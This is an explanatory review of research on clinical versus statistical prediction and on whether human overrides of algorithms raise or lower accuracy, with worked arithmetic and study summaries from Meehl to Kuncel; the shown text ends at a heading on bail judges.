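# Does human judgment lower the accuracy of algorithmic predictions? The evidence

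## What does it mean for human judgment to lower an algorithm's accuracy?

Courts, hospitals, banks and employers use algorithms to predict things like whether a defendant will miss a court date, whether a patient is developing an infection, or whether a borrower will repay. Often a judge, nurse or loan officer sees the prediction and may decide differently. Psychologists have compared expert judgment with statistical formulas since the mid-twentieth century. Economists, doctors and computer scientists have since studied the narrower question of whether people who can change an algorithm's prediction make the final answer more or less accurate.

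A case from an emergency room in Henderson, Nevada, shows why people want someone there who can override an algorithm. According to Scientific American, the hospital's electronic system flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids, as protocol required. Hart then saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, and staff have to be careful about giving fluids to patients with kidney failure. According to Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, he objected, but the supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. The patient got a slow infusion instead only after a physician stepped in.

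The flag may have been right, since dialysis patients get sepsis too. The physician replaced the treatment that the hospital had attached to it. Most people would want Hart there, but we can learn little from one good catch about how such decisions turn out overall, because the same freedom lets another nurse hold back fluids from a patient who needs them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) write that when bail judges depart from an algorithm, they may be adding information that it lacks, or they may be bringing back the biases and mistakes that it was meant to remove. Deciding between these explanations is largely a matter of counting, which is easy to get wrong.

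### The terms

In this field, an algorithm is any fixed procedure that turns data about a case into a prediction. It can be a neural network or something a clerk could work out on paper. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the algorithm that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013 to score defendants awaiting trial, which consists of twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while an earlier case was pending added 7 points, a prior conviction for felony escape added 3, and the lack of a verified local address added 2. Totals up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. A defendant with a pending case, a prior misdemeanor conviction, a history of drug abuse and no verified address scored 13, a moderate risk. If he also had no verified means of support, he scored 14, a high risk.

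A mechanical prediction (older writers say actuarial or statistical) comes from a fixed rule that combines the facts and always gives the same answer to the same data. Clinical judgment means combining the facts in one's head without such a rule, and the term covers judges and managers as well as clinicians. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) distinguishes the two by how the facts are combined, whatever their source. If a psychiatrist rates how hostile a patient seems from 1 to 5 and a formula uses that rating, the prediction is still mechanical.

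An override is a person's decision to replace the algorithm's answer in a particular case. Aided judgment is the broader arrangement in which a person sees the algorithm's answer and has the final say, whether or not she uses it. In its two common forms, the person gets either the algorithm's prediction alone or the prediction with a recommended action. McKay places these forms on a scale, taken from the economist Alex Albright, that runs from decisions made without an algorithm to decisions made entirely by a rule.

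Private information is information available to the person but not to the algorithm. Hart's view of the catheter is a typical example, and a rare fact that clearly shows a formula's prediction to be wrong is called a "broken leg". But private information need not be useful. Angelova and colleagues include both the aggravating risk factors noted on a defendant's pretrial report, which help predict misconduct, and facts such as whether the local football team won that week.

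### Three comparisons

Researchers can measure how well people and algorithms perform together using any of three comparisons, which can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

Accuracy can be compared in three ways. The first compares a person alone with an algorithm alone. This helps an organisation choose if it can have only one of them, but it doesn't show what happens when the person sees the algorithm's output. The second compares a person aided by the algorithm with the same person unaided. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls a gain on this comparison human augmentation. The third compares the aided person with the algorithm alone. Only this comparison can show whether adding a human lowers accuracy, because its baseline is the algorithm without the human.

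Vaccaro and colleagues report two results that show how much the comparisons can diverge. Both come from one set of experiments in which the interface, the participant pool and the algorithm's accuracy were the same and only the task differed.

| Task | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Person with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

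On the hotel reviews, people working with the algorithm were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but 4 points less accurate than the algorithm alone. This result could accurately be reported as a gain or a loss, depending on the comparison. On the birds, people working with the algorithm were 17 points more accurate than the algorithm alone and 9 points more accurate than people alone.

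The bird result is also a case of synergy, which means that the person with the algorithm does better than either of them alone. Synergy is a stiffer test than beating the algorithm whenever the person is the better of the two. Had the pair scored 77% on the birds, people would have improved on the algorithm's 73% while falling short of what they managed without it. Where the algorithm is the more accurate partner, as with the hotel reviews, beating it and achieving synergy come to the same thing. (How far a pair can climb above its better member depends on how much their errors overlap.)

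Many studies report only augmentation. As Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, this makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the realistic alternative is then a person without help. But measuring augmentation cannot show that the person adds anything to the algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues from several earlier experiments that the hotel-review pattern is typical, in which advice from an algorithm improves people's predictions but their decisions about when to depart from it are usually wrong.

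### Counting right and wrong answers

The simplest score is the hit rate, or accuracy: correct answers as a share of all answers. It lumps together two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a "yes" that should have been "no", such as a sepsis flag on a patient without sepsis. A false negative is a "no" that should have been "yes". Sensitivity is the share of the true cases that get a "yes". (Signal-detection researchers use "hit rate" for sensitivity, which causes some confusion.)

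Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease. An algorithm flags 240 patients, of whom 120 are ill and 120 are healthy. It therefore misses 80 ill patients and correctly leaves 680 healthy ones unflagged. It is right in 120 + 680 = 800 cases, so its accuracy is 80%. It flags 120 of the 200 ill patients, so its sensitivity is 60%. Predicting that no patient is ill would also be 80% accurate, but its sensitivity would be zero.

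### The break-even rule

Suppose a reviewer then checks the 1,000 cases and overrides the algorithm in 100 of them. Because each case is a yes-or-no question, every override either corrects an error or introduces one. If 40 of the overrides are right, the reviewer corrects 40 errors and introduces 60. The number of correct answers falls from 800 to 780, and accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

This reviewer is twice as good as chance at finding the algorithm's errors, even though her overrides make the results worse. If she had picked her 100 cases at random, the algorithm would have been right in about 80 of them, so only about 20 overrides would have been correct and accuracy would have dropped to 74%.

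In general, if a reviewer makes *k* overrides and a share *p* of them are right, the number of correct answers changes by

*kp* − *k*(1 − *p*) = *k*(2*p* − 1),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than one half. Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. (With more than two possible answers the bar can be lower, because an override may swap one wrong answer for another and do no harm. The reviewer then has to be right more often than the algorithm was in the cases she changes.)

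The more accurate the algorithm, the harder it is for overrides to raise accuracy, even though the algorithm's own accuracy does not appear in the formula. Random overrides are right 20% of the time if the algorithm is right 80% of the time, but only 5% of the time if it is right 95% of the time. Overriding an algorithm with accuracy *a* in response to a warning sign raises accuracy only if the sign is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as common among the algorithm's errors as among its correct answers. That is 4 times at 80% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. The reviewer in the example overrode 40 of the algorithm's 200 errors (20%) and 60 of its 800 correct answers (7.5%), a ratio of about 2.7, which is below the required 4.

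The reviewer above lowers accuracy even though she overrides wrong answers at more than twice the rate of right ones, so people can spot a tool's errors without their overrides improving accuracy. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. It found that they were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was an incorrect estimate of risk. This is evidence that people don't simply accept the tool's score, but to know whether their overrides help, we need the share of them that were right.

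### When errors differ in cost

So far a missed illness and a false alarm have counted the same, but people rarely consider them equally bad. The table is based on the assumption that a miss does nine times the harm of a false alarm. It shows the results for the algorithm above when the reviewer makes 100 overrides, 40 of them right, and either all of them change "healthy" to "ill" or all of them change "ill" to "healthy".

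| | Correct | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Total harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 800 | 80 | 120 | 60% | 840 |
| Reviewer turns 100 "no" answers into "yes" | 780 | 40 | 180 | 80% | 540 |
| Reviewer turns 100 "yes" answers into "no" | 780 | 140 | 80 | 30% | 1,340 |

Accuracy is 78% in both of the reviewer's rows, but she reduces the harm by more than a third in one and increases it by more than half in the other.

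The break-even point shifts when one kind of error is more harmful than the other. Let *F* be the harm from a false positive and *N* the harm from a false negative. An override from "no" to "yes" avoids *N* if it is right and adds *F* if it is wrong, so such overrides reduce expected harm when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *N*). For overrides from "yes" to "no", the threshold is *N*/(*F* + *N*). Both thresholds are one half when the harms are equal. If a false negative is nine times as harmful as a false positive, a reviewer needs to be right more than 10% of the time when adding flags and more than 90% of the time when cancelling them. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly note that in radiology and bail, where rare errors can be extremely harmful, it may be worth keeping people in the process if they catch those errors, even where the algorithm is more accurate on average.

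However, the reviewer who added 100 flags raised the total from 240 to 340, and the hospital could have had 340 flags without her. Most algorithms produce a score, and somebody chooses the cutoff above which the score becomes a "yes". If misses are so harmful, the hospital can simply lower the cutoff. The reviewer's results should therefore be compared with those of the algorithm when its cutoff is set to flag 340 patients. If 50 of the next 100 patients in its ranking are ill, the algorithm catches 170 cases to her 160, with fewer false alarms, and her judgment has lowered accuracy. If only 30 are ill, the algorithm catches 150, and her judgment has added something that the score could not.

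Angelova and colleagues' study of bail separates two reasons a judge may override an algorithm's recommendation. She may rank defendants differently from the algorithm, or she may agree with its ranking but want to release more or fewer people than its designers did. Only the first reason reflects her skill at prediction. So they take the judge's misconduct rate (the share of the defendants she releases who fail to appear in court or are arrested again) and subtract the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same proportion of defendants, starting from the lowest scores. The difference is zero for a judge who differs from the algorithm only in leniency. A positive difference means her discretion made decisions less accurate, and a negative difference means it made them more accurate.

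The subtraction is meaningful only if everyone agrees on what the decision is for. Bail decisions nearly meet this condition because the law in the city studied lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, though a judge might still care more about a new arrest than a missed hearing. Other work, such as college advising, is further from meeting it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advisors who work with an algorithm, treats discretion as a way to learn more from students and fit the help to them, and argues that the quality of such decisions does not depend mainly on predictive accuracy. An advisor could score worse than the algorithm on every measure above and still be better at helping a struggling student.

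## What did Meehl and his successors find when they compared experts with formulas?

Most of the older research compares a person alone with an algorithm alone, the first of the three comparisons. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 parolees from three prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each parolee, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts thought favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, whereas the count gave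 a prediction for everyone.

In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of a formula. The formula used only a student's aptitude-test score and high-school record. The counsellors had both of these, along with interest and personality tests, an eight-page form covering topics such as hobbies and siblings, notes from a preliminary interview, and an interview of their own. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, but for men the formula explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades.

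The gap was much wider in a 1941 study by Wittman, who predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. She used a 30-item scale, and the hospital's psychiatrists made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment. Calculated from the percentages that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale was correct for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. Many of the items were themselves psychiatric impressions, such as whether a patient's character was more "anal" or "oral". The scale therefore still relied on clinicians to observe the patient, and replaced them only in combining the observations.

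By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed them in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He scored one of them for the clinicians and the rest as ties or wins for the formula. (The exception turned out to contain a statistical error, and should have been a tie.)

Meehl set two conditions for a fair comparison. First, the clinician and the formula should work from the same data, or at least the formula should have no data that the clinician lacks. Second, researchers must test the formula on cases they didn't use to build it, which statisticians call cross-validation. A formula fitted to one batch of cases picks up chance patterns in that batch, so it predicts those cases more accurately than it will predict new ones. Burgess largely avoided this problem because he chose his factors in advance and weighted them equally.

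In 1966 Jack Sawyer published a further review, which separated how people collect the facts from how they combine them.

### The count of 136 studies

The best-known count is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. They looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions of health or human behaviour. Both methods had to predict outcomes for the same people, using either the same information or, for one method, only part of what the other had. The researchers excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge difficult cases while the formula had to answer them all. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less.

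This left 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on subjects from diagnosis to business failure. Some studies tested many judges or formulas, so the researchers gave each study one result, the median difference between its human and mechanical predictions. They converted the results to a common scale and treated a difference of less than 0.1 as a tie.

Mechanical prediction was more accurate in 63 studies, the two methods were roughly equal in 65, and clinicians were more accurate in 8. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate. If the methods were equally accurate, the 71 studies with a clear winner should have split about evenly.

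Grove and Meehl's 1996 summary gives the counts as 64, 64 and 8. One study moved between the first two groups, which doesn't change the conclusion. It probably moved because its median was close to the 0.1 cutoff, which Grove and Meehl admit is somewhat arbitrary.

The cutoff for a tie has more effect on how the results look. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to hit rates of 50% and 60%, so a study would count as a tie if the clinicians were right 50% of the time and the formula 59%, or the reverse.

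When experts and formulas were equally accurate, Meehl thought people should use the formula because it is cheaper. He once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Cost is a good reason to choose the formula if a hospital must use one or the other. But two equally accurate methods can make mistakes on different patients, so a tie doesn't show whether a clinician could improve the formula's answers.

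The researchers had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better than formulas. The eight exceptions had no field or profession in common, though in seven of them the clinicians had more data than the formula. But extra data did not reliably help. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview data, and neither more experience nor more training made much difference.

### Mental health, hiring and admissions

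*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only mental health practitioners. It included 67 studies from 56 years of research. Among the most rigorous studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. This is close to Grove's figure, but the two analyses must share many studies, so they are not independent.

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples of employees and students. They measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 when predictions have no linear relation to outcomes and 1 when the two match perfectly. They reported two estimates of the formulas' accuracy. The higher one is for an employer that has refined the weights with plenty of data, and the lower one is for an employer that takes the weights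 from one sample and applies them to the next group of applicants.

| Outcome predicted | Samples | Formula, higher estimate | Formula, lower estimate | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

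The advancement row shows why Meehl insisted on cross-validation. The formulas' average correlation was 0.50 before any correction, compared with 0.36 for the experts, but that advantage disappears on the stricter estimate.

The tie in the last row is less certain than it looks. In one of its three samples, which had only 38 students, faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula. Without that sample, the experts' average correlation would fall to about 0.38.

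Formulas predict job performance better than experts on either estimate. Kuncel and colleagues describe the gain as more than 50%, and Neumann and colleagues (2021) repeat the 50% figure in their own work on hiring. The figure refers to the increase in correlation (0.44 is 57% higher than 0.28), not the number of good hires. On the lower estimate, the increase would be 43%. Kuncel and colleagues calculate that an employer who hires about three in ten applicants and lets experts combine the information in their heads loses roughly a quarter of the improvement in hiring that its tests and interviews could have produced.

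### Why the formulas did better

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg found a way to separate what clinicians know from how reliably they apply it. He used the judgments of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each clinician he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgments from the scores, without using the patients' real diagnoses. When he tested the formulas against the real diagnoses, they did slightly better than the clinicians had. A 1981 review counted 15 replications on various tasks.

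This is because each formula used the average weight its clinician gave each score, and used the same weights for every patient. The clinician might give a score more weight on Monday than on Tuesday, and most of these variations had nothing to do with the patients.

Psychologists analyse this with the lens model, a framework that Egon Brunswik devised in the 1950s. It uses two linear formulas built from the same facts, one fitted to the real outcomes and the other to the judge's predictions. The judge's accuracy *r*, measured as a correlation, is then

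*r* = *GES* + *C*√(1 − *E*²)√(1 − *S*²).

Here *E* is the accuracy of the formula fitted to outcomes, and *S* is the judge's consistency, or how closely her predictions follow the formula fitted to them. *G* is how closely the two formulas agree, which shows how good the judge's weights are. *C* is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. Useful private information shows up in *C*, as does any real pattern she sees that a linear formula misses.

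Suppose the formula's accuracy is 0.50, the judge's weights are good (*G* = 0.90), her consistency is 0.75 and *C* is zero. Her accuracy is 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75, or about 0.34. Goldberg's procedure removes the inconsistency by setting *S* to 1, which raises the result to 0.45. To match the formula without becoming more consistent, she would need a *C* of about 0.28. Kuncel and colleagues report from an earlier meta-analysis of lens-model studies that *C* is typically zero or very small. A low *C* is unsurprising for judges like Goldberg's, who saw only the test scores and had no private information.

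The exact weights in a formula matter less than one might expect. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), Robyn Dawes examined formulas without optimised weights. The simplest puts every fact on the same scale and adds them up. Suppose there are two uncorrelated predictors, and the ideal formula gives the first twice the weight of the second. The sum with equal weights has a correlation of 0.95 with the ideally weighted sum, so if the ideal formula's accuracy is 0.50, the equal-weights formula's is about 0.47. If the predictors are positively correlated, as test scores usually are, the loss is smaller.

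Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores performed worse than properly weighted formulas. But when raw scores are added, whichever fact varies over the widest range dominates the total, so this is not quite the method Dawes recommended. The main requirement is to pick relevant facts and count each in the right direction, and experts are often well placed to do that.

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of pathologists shows the same division of labour. The pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features of the tissue, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients survived. A formula that combined the ratings of the separate features did predict survival, so the pathologists had observed useful information that their overall ratings did not reflect.

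Clinicians also have little chance to learn from their mistakes, since many never find out what happened to the people they assessed. But feedback alone may not be enough. In a 1965 study, over 861 trials, Goldberg told judges immediately whether each MMPI diagnosis was right, and their accuracy still did not come close to that of a formula that weighted four scores equally. Grove and Meehl conclude from the wider research that feedback sometimes raises weaker clinicians to the level of better ones but does not make the better ones more accurate than formulas.

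### Objections

Robert Holt, a clinical psychologist, disputed Meehl's reading of the evidence for decades. He argued that many of the studies were unfair to clinicians. The formula's builders had studied how past cases turned out, while the clinicians often had to predict something outside their normal work, such as college grades, without similar preparation. He wanted a test of clinicians who had first studied the outcome they were predicting and who used statistics where useful.

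Holt was right that a formula's win over an unprepared clinician is little evidence of what a prepared one could do. The feedback studies partly address his objection. Grove and Meehl add that anything clinicians learn from studying their mistakes can also go into the formula, which will apply it every time. This reply is strongest for facts that can be recorded and that occur often enough to estimate their weight, and weaker for rare ones.

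Evidence from medicine is less favourable to formulas. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (*PLOS ONE*, 2015) covered studies in which doctors and a rule assessed the same patients and an objective test established who was ill. The rules used statistics from past patients to estimate whether a new patient had a disease. In the limited number of studies available, they were rarely better than the doctors.

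The review attributes the differences largely to where doctors and rules set the threshold between ill and healthy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a blood clot. Doctors send 500 home and miss 4 clots, while a rule sends 650 home and misses 9. The rule spares 145 more healthy people further tests but misses 5 more clots. These figures can't show which ranks patients better by risk, because the doctors and the rule sent different numbers home.

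The same problem affects some of the 136 studies in Grove's count, since a hit rate treats misses and false alarms alike. It affects Kuncel's correlations less where experts rated applicants on a scale, because those ratings involved no cutoff. The medical results also differ less from the earlier ones than they first appear to, since nearly half of Grove's studies were ties. Together, the medical and earlier results suggest that doctors making diagnoses may do better against formulas than interviewers predicting job performance do.

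### Replacement and review

Most of these studies examine replacing experts with formulas, not having experts review the formulas' predictions. Very few of the experts saw the formula's answer before giving their own.

Grove and Meehl nevertheless use the break-even rule to argue against clinicians who cite the broken leg to defend overriding a formula. By that rule, clinicians who are less accurate overall than the formula must be wrong in more than half of the yes-or-no cases where they disagree with it.

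The phrase "broken leg" comes from an example in Meehl's 1954 book. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but a researcher then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone would override the formula. Grove and Meehl point out that both the injury and its consequence are practically certain here. A parole board that thinks it has spotted something special about a prisoner is usually unsure of both the fact and its consequence.

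But they also see that their arithmetic counts all disagreements together, and that most of these may not involve special facts. Suppose a clinician and a formula disagree in 200 cases out of 1,000. In 20 of them she has noticed a special fact like a broken leg, and she is right in 18. In the other 180 she has weighed the ordinary facts differently, and she is right in 70. She is therefore right in 88 of the disagreements and the formula in 112, so she gets 24 fewer cases right than the formula. If she had seen the formula's answers and overridden only those 20, she would have been right in 16 more cases than the formula.

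An expert who is less accurate than a formula can therefore still improve it if she can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. Grove and Meehl suggested teaching clinicians that the formula is usually more accurate and that they should depart from it only for very clear reasons. They called this an important research question and knew of no study that addressed it, although judges in an earlier experiment had seen the results of a rule Goldberg devised for the MMPI.

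## What happens when experts see the formula's answer and may overrule it?

The best theoretical argument for letting people overrule a formula is Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg. The formula can be right about the professor's cinema visits in general, but someone who has seen his cast knows better whether he will go this Friday. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on denying that statistics apply to individuals. Earlier critics conceded less to the formula. In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport called it a fallacy to reason that, if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Dawes and colleagues reply that if statistics did not apply to individuals, there would have been no point in testing the Salk vaccine on groups of people in 1954.

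A formula's weights come from past cases, so they can't reflect a fact that almost never occurred in those cases. If one person in 5,000 is in a hip cast, a set of 10,000 records will contain about two. Nobody could estimate a reliable weight from two cases, and many other rare events could also keep a man at home. A person can take the cast into account without any records because she knows that it makes going out difficult.

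But if such facts are rare, spotting them can't raise accuracy by much. Suppose a formula is right in 70% of ordinary cases, and that 100 cases in 10,000 contain a decisive fact that makes its answer wrong. A reviewer spots and corrects all 100. She also overrides the formula in 5% of the other 9,900 cases because she thinks she sees something special, but she picks those cases no better than chance. In those 495 cases she corrects about 149 errors and introduces about 347. She ends up with 98 fewer correct answers than the formula, despite catching every decisive fact. She would beat the formula only if she mistook fewer than about 2.5% of the ordinary cases for special ones.

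### Three early tests

Goldberg's work on the MMPI questionnaire provided an early test. His best-known rule for telling psychotic from neurotic patients added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two others. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, reports that the rule was right in 70% of cases, while 29 judges were right in 62% on average and the best of them in 67%. When Leonard Rorer and Goldberg later showed judges the rule's output, their accuracy improved modestly, but each of them would have done better by always following the rule. With only two possible diagnoses, this means that more than half of each judge's overrides must have been wrong.

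These judges had only the test scores, so they could not find a broken leg and could depart from the rule only by reading the same numbers differently. The lens-model studies found almost nothing useful in such departures, but the MMPI may be a partial exception. Ganzach (1998) points out that *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) found some accuracy in the judges' diagnoses that a linear formula could not capture. For example, a judge might give weight to one score only when another is high. So the judges may have had something to add to the rule, but too little to make up for their other departures from it.

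The experts had more information in a study by Leli and Filskov (1984), *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*. Five clinical psychologists, with an average of almost 14 years' experience, and five interns read the intelligence-test records of 24 people, half of whom had brain damage. The rule compared each person's IQ with the IQ expected from their education and occupation. The raters had the same information, plus the person's age and sex, the scores on each part of the test and an older index of mental deterioration. They classified the 24 records first without the rule's answer, then with it printed at the bottom of each record.

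| | Unimpaired, correct (of 12) | Impaired, correct (of 12) | Total correct (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 11 | 9 | 20 (83%) |
| Clinicians alone | 6 | 8 | 14 (58%) |
| Clinicians with the rule | 11 | 7 | 18 (75%) |
| Interns alone | 9 | 6 | 15 (63%) |
| Interns with the rule | 10 | 6 | 16 (67%) |

(The 1989 review gives the last figure as 68%.)

Both groups improved but still scored below the rule. However, the raters' percentages are not averages, because Leli and Filskov credited a group with a correct answer only if at least four of its five members were right. This requirement did not apply to the rule. If five clinicians were each right 81% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their group would score only about 75%.

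With the rule's help, three of the five clinicians did at least as well as the rule, with one getting 21 records right and two matching its 20. The other two did worse, so the clinicians averaged at most 19.8, perhaps only a fraction of a record below the rule. Even the gap of two records between the group and the rule was too small to rule out chance. The interns' gap of four records was significant on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than a two-tailed test. One intern had matched the rule before seeing it, but missed one more impaired person after seeing it and so fell behind.

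The clinicians improved only on the unimpaired people. Once they had the rule, they recognised many more of them, but one fewer of the impaired. The rule alone did better than the aided clinicians on the impaired people, so anyone worried mostly about missing brain damage would have even less reason to prefer the clinicians' answers. Some of the improvement may also have come from reading the same records a second time.

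Leli and Filskov asked the raters how sure they were of each answer. If reviewers are more accurate when they feel sure, they can limit their overrides to those cases. For the clinicians, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was weak, averaging 0.13 without the rule and 0.27 with it. The interns' average rose from 0.19 to 0.50, but Leli and Filskov suspected that many of them were simply more confident when they called someone unimpaired.

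The third test, in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986), used a baseball rule with the same 70% accuracy as Goldberg's. As Dawes and colleagues describe the experiment, people had to identify past winners of the National League's Most Valuable Player award, excluding pitchers. The researchers told them, correctly, that 70% of the time the award had gone to the player whose team finished higher in the standings. Following this rule every time would have produced 14 right answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew less both averaged fewer than 14. The knowledgeable group did worse and reported using the rule less often.

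This comes closer than the MMPI study to testing the broken-leg case, because a baseball fan may remember who won in a given year, which is the best kind of private information. Someone who used her memory when she was certain, and the rule the rest of the time, should have beaten 14. The knowledgeable group probably remembered more winners than the others, but they still lost more by abandoning the rule than they gained. However, these "experts" had done well on a test of baseball rules and terminology. They were not professionals making a decision they had trained for.

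### Too many exceptions

Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who can override a formula apparently find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. They suggested that clinicians might outperform the formula if they overrode it more sparingly, but said that nobody had studied this adequately. Four years later, Dawes and colleagues still described the number of contexts studied as small.

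The diagnosis fits the results, but the three tests can't establish that it holds for experts in general. In all three, people worked from paper on questions that had no consequences for anyone. The studies are reasonably good evidence that people who see the same facts as a decent formula should not expect to improve on it by weighing those facts again. They are much weaker evidence about a nurse or parole officer who has met the person being assessed.

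An episode at the University of Oregon suggests how people come to see too many exceptions to a formula. Dawes had found that a cutoff based on grades and test scores could have removed 55% of the applicants the psychology department's admissions committee rejected and none of those it accepted. Before the department relied on the cutoff, he tried it on the next year's applicants. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed, but he included anyone below the cutoff who seemed to him to have a strength that grades and scores didn't reflect. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of these applicants highly enough to have any chance of admission.

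According to Dawes and colleagues, this was because for every applicant below the cutoff with a particular strength, there was another above it with a comparable strength. An applicant with an unusual strength looks like an exception when considered alone, but much less so when compared with the other applicants. The committee's ratings don't measure who would have done well in graduate school, though, so its members may have been wrong about some of these applicants.

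Meeting the person doesn't guarantee useful private information either. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978, in which interviewers had each prisoner's record and spoke to him. Their ratings of his prospects and the risks he posed had a correlation of at most 0.06 with what happened in the following year. A formula using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) reached 0.22, which is still modest.

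The researchers could follow up only the prisoners whom the board released, about 85% of those it decided on. If the interviewers were good at spotting the most dangerous prisoners and kept them in prison, that skill would not appear in the comparison. Dawes and colleagues concede this possibility, but object that defenders of expert judgment have to invent a new explanation of this kind for each unfavourable result.

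Some doctors seem to have had useful information that the formulas lacked. In a 1989 study, a critical care specialist who had examined the patients and taken their histories predicted more accurately than APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive care. In another study from that year, doctors who had seen their patients made more accurate diagnoses than a statistical formula. Doctors could have used this extra information to override the formulas, but in both studies they worked independently of them, so the results don't show how well they would have chosen when to override.

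### Putting the expert's opinion into the formula

Clinicians sometimes reply that they use both methods, which complement each other. Grove and Meehl regard this as a plausible-sounding way to avoid the question. The choice between expert and formula matters only when they disagree, and if the clinician then decides in her head, the result is clinical judgment, even if she looked at the formula first.

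Instead of overruling the formula, an expert can write down her opinion and let a second formula combine it with the first one's prediction. The second formula weights her opinion based on how accurate such opinions have been in past cases. Sawyer, whose 1966 review separated collecting facts from combining them, thought that clinicians could contribute most by supplying judgments for a formula to combine. Dawes and colleagues cite the same review among the evidence that clinicians do worse than the formula when they adjust its answer informally.

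An expert can add accuracy under this arrangement even if she is less accurate than the formula and has no idea when to override it. Suppose the formula's predictions have a correlation of *a* with the outcome, the expert's have a correlation of *b*, and the two sets of predictions have a correlation of *r* with each other. With the best weights, the accuracy *R* of the combination is given by

*R*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*abr*)/(1 − *r*²).

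Take the hiring figures from the review by Kuncel and colleagues, where formulas had a correlation of 0.44 with job performance and experts 0.28. If *r* is 0.2, the combination reaches 0.48. If *r* is 0.4, it reaches only 0.45, and at about 0.64 the expert adds nothing, because everything useful in her opinion is already in the formula. In that case the best weight on her opinion is zero, and asking for it costs time but no accuracy. (This assumes enough past cases to estimate the weights well.)

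Dawes and colleagues recommend using experts' judgment to improve the formula, rather than combining it with the formula's answer as others had proposed. They would add any fact that clinicians consider important, including overall impressions such as how much an interviewer liked someone, and then check whether it predicts anything. Einhorn's formula for Hodgkin's disease already used pathologists' ratings in this way. If doctors beat a formula because they know more about the patient, adding what they know to the formula may remove their advantage. Dawes and colleagues report that APACHE-III, the successor to the system that lost to the critical-care specialist, was better than doctors' judgment at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

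None of this solves the broken-leg problem, because a combined formula gives the expert's opinion the same weight in every case. If she is certain that the professor will stay home on Friday because he is in a hip cast, her rating lowers the prediction no more than an equally low rating based on a hunch would. If her opinion has only a modest weight, the formula may still predict that he will go to the cinema.

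## Do bail judges improve on the risk scores they are given?

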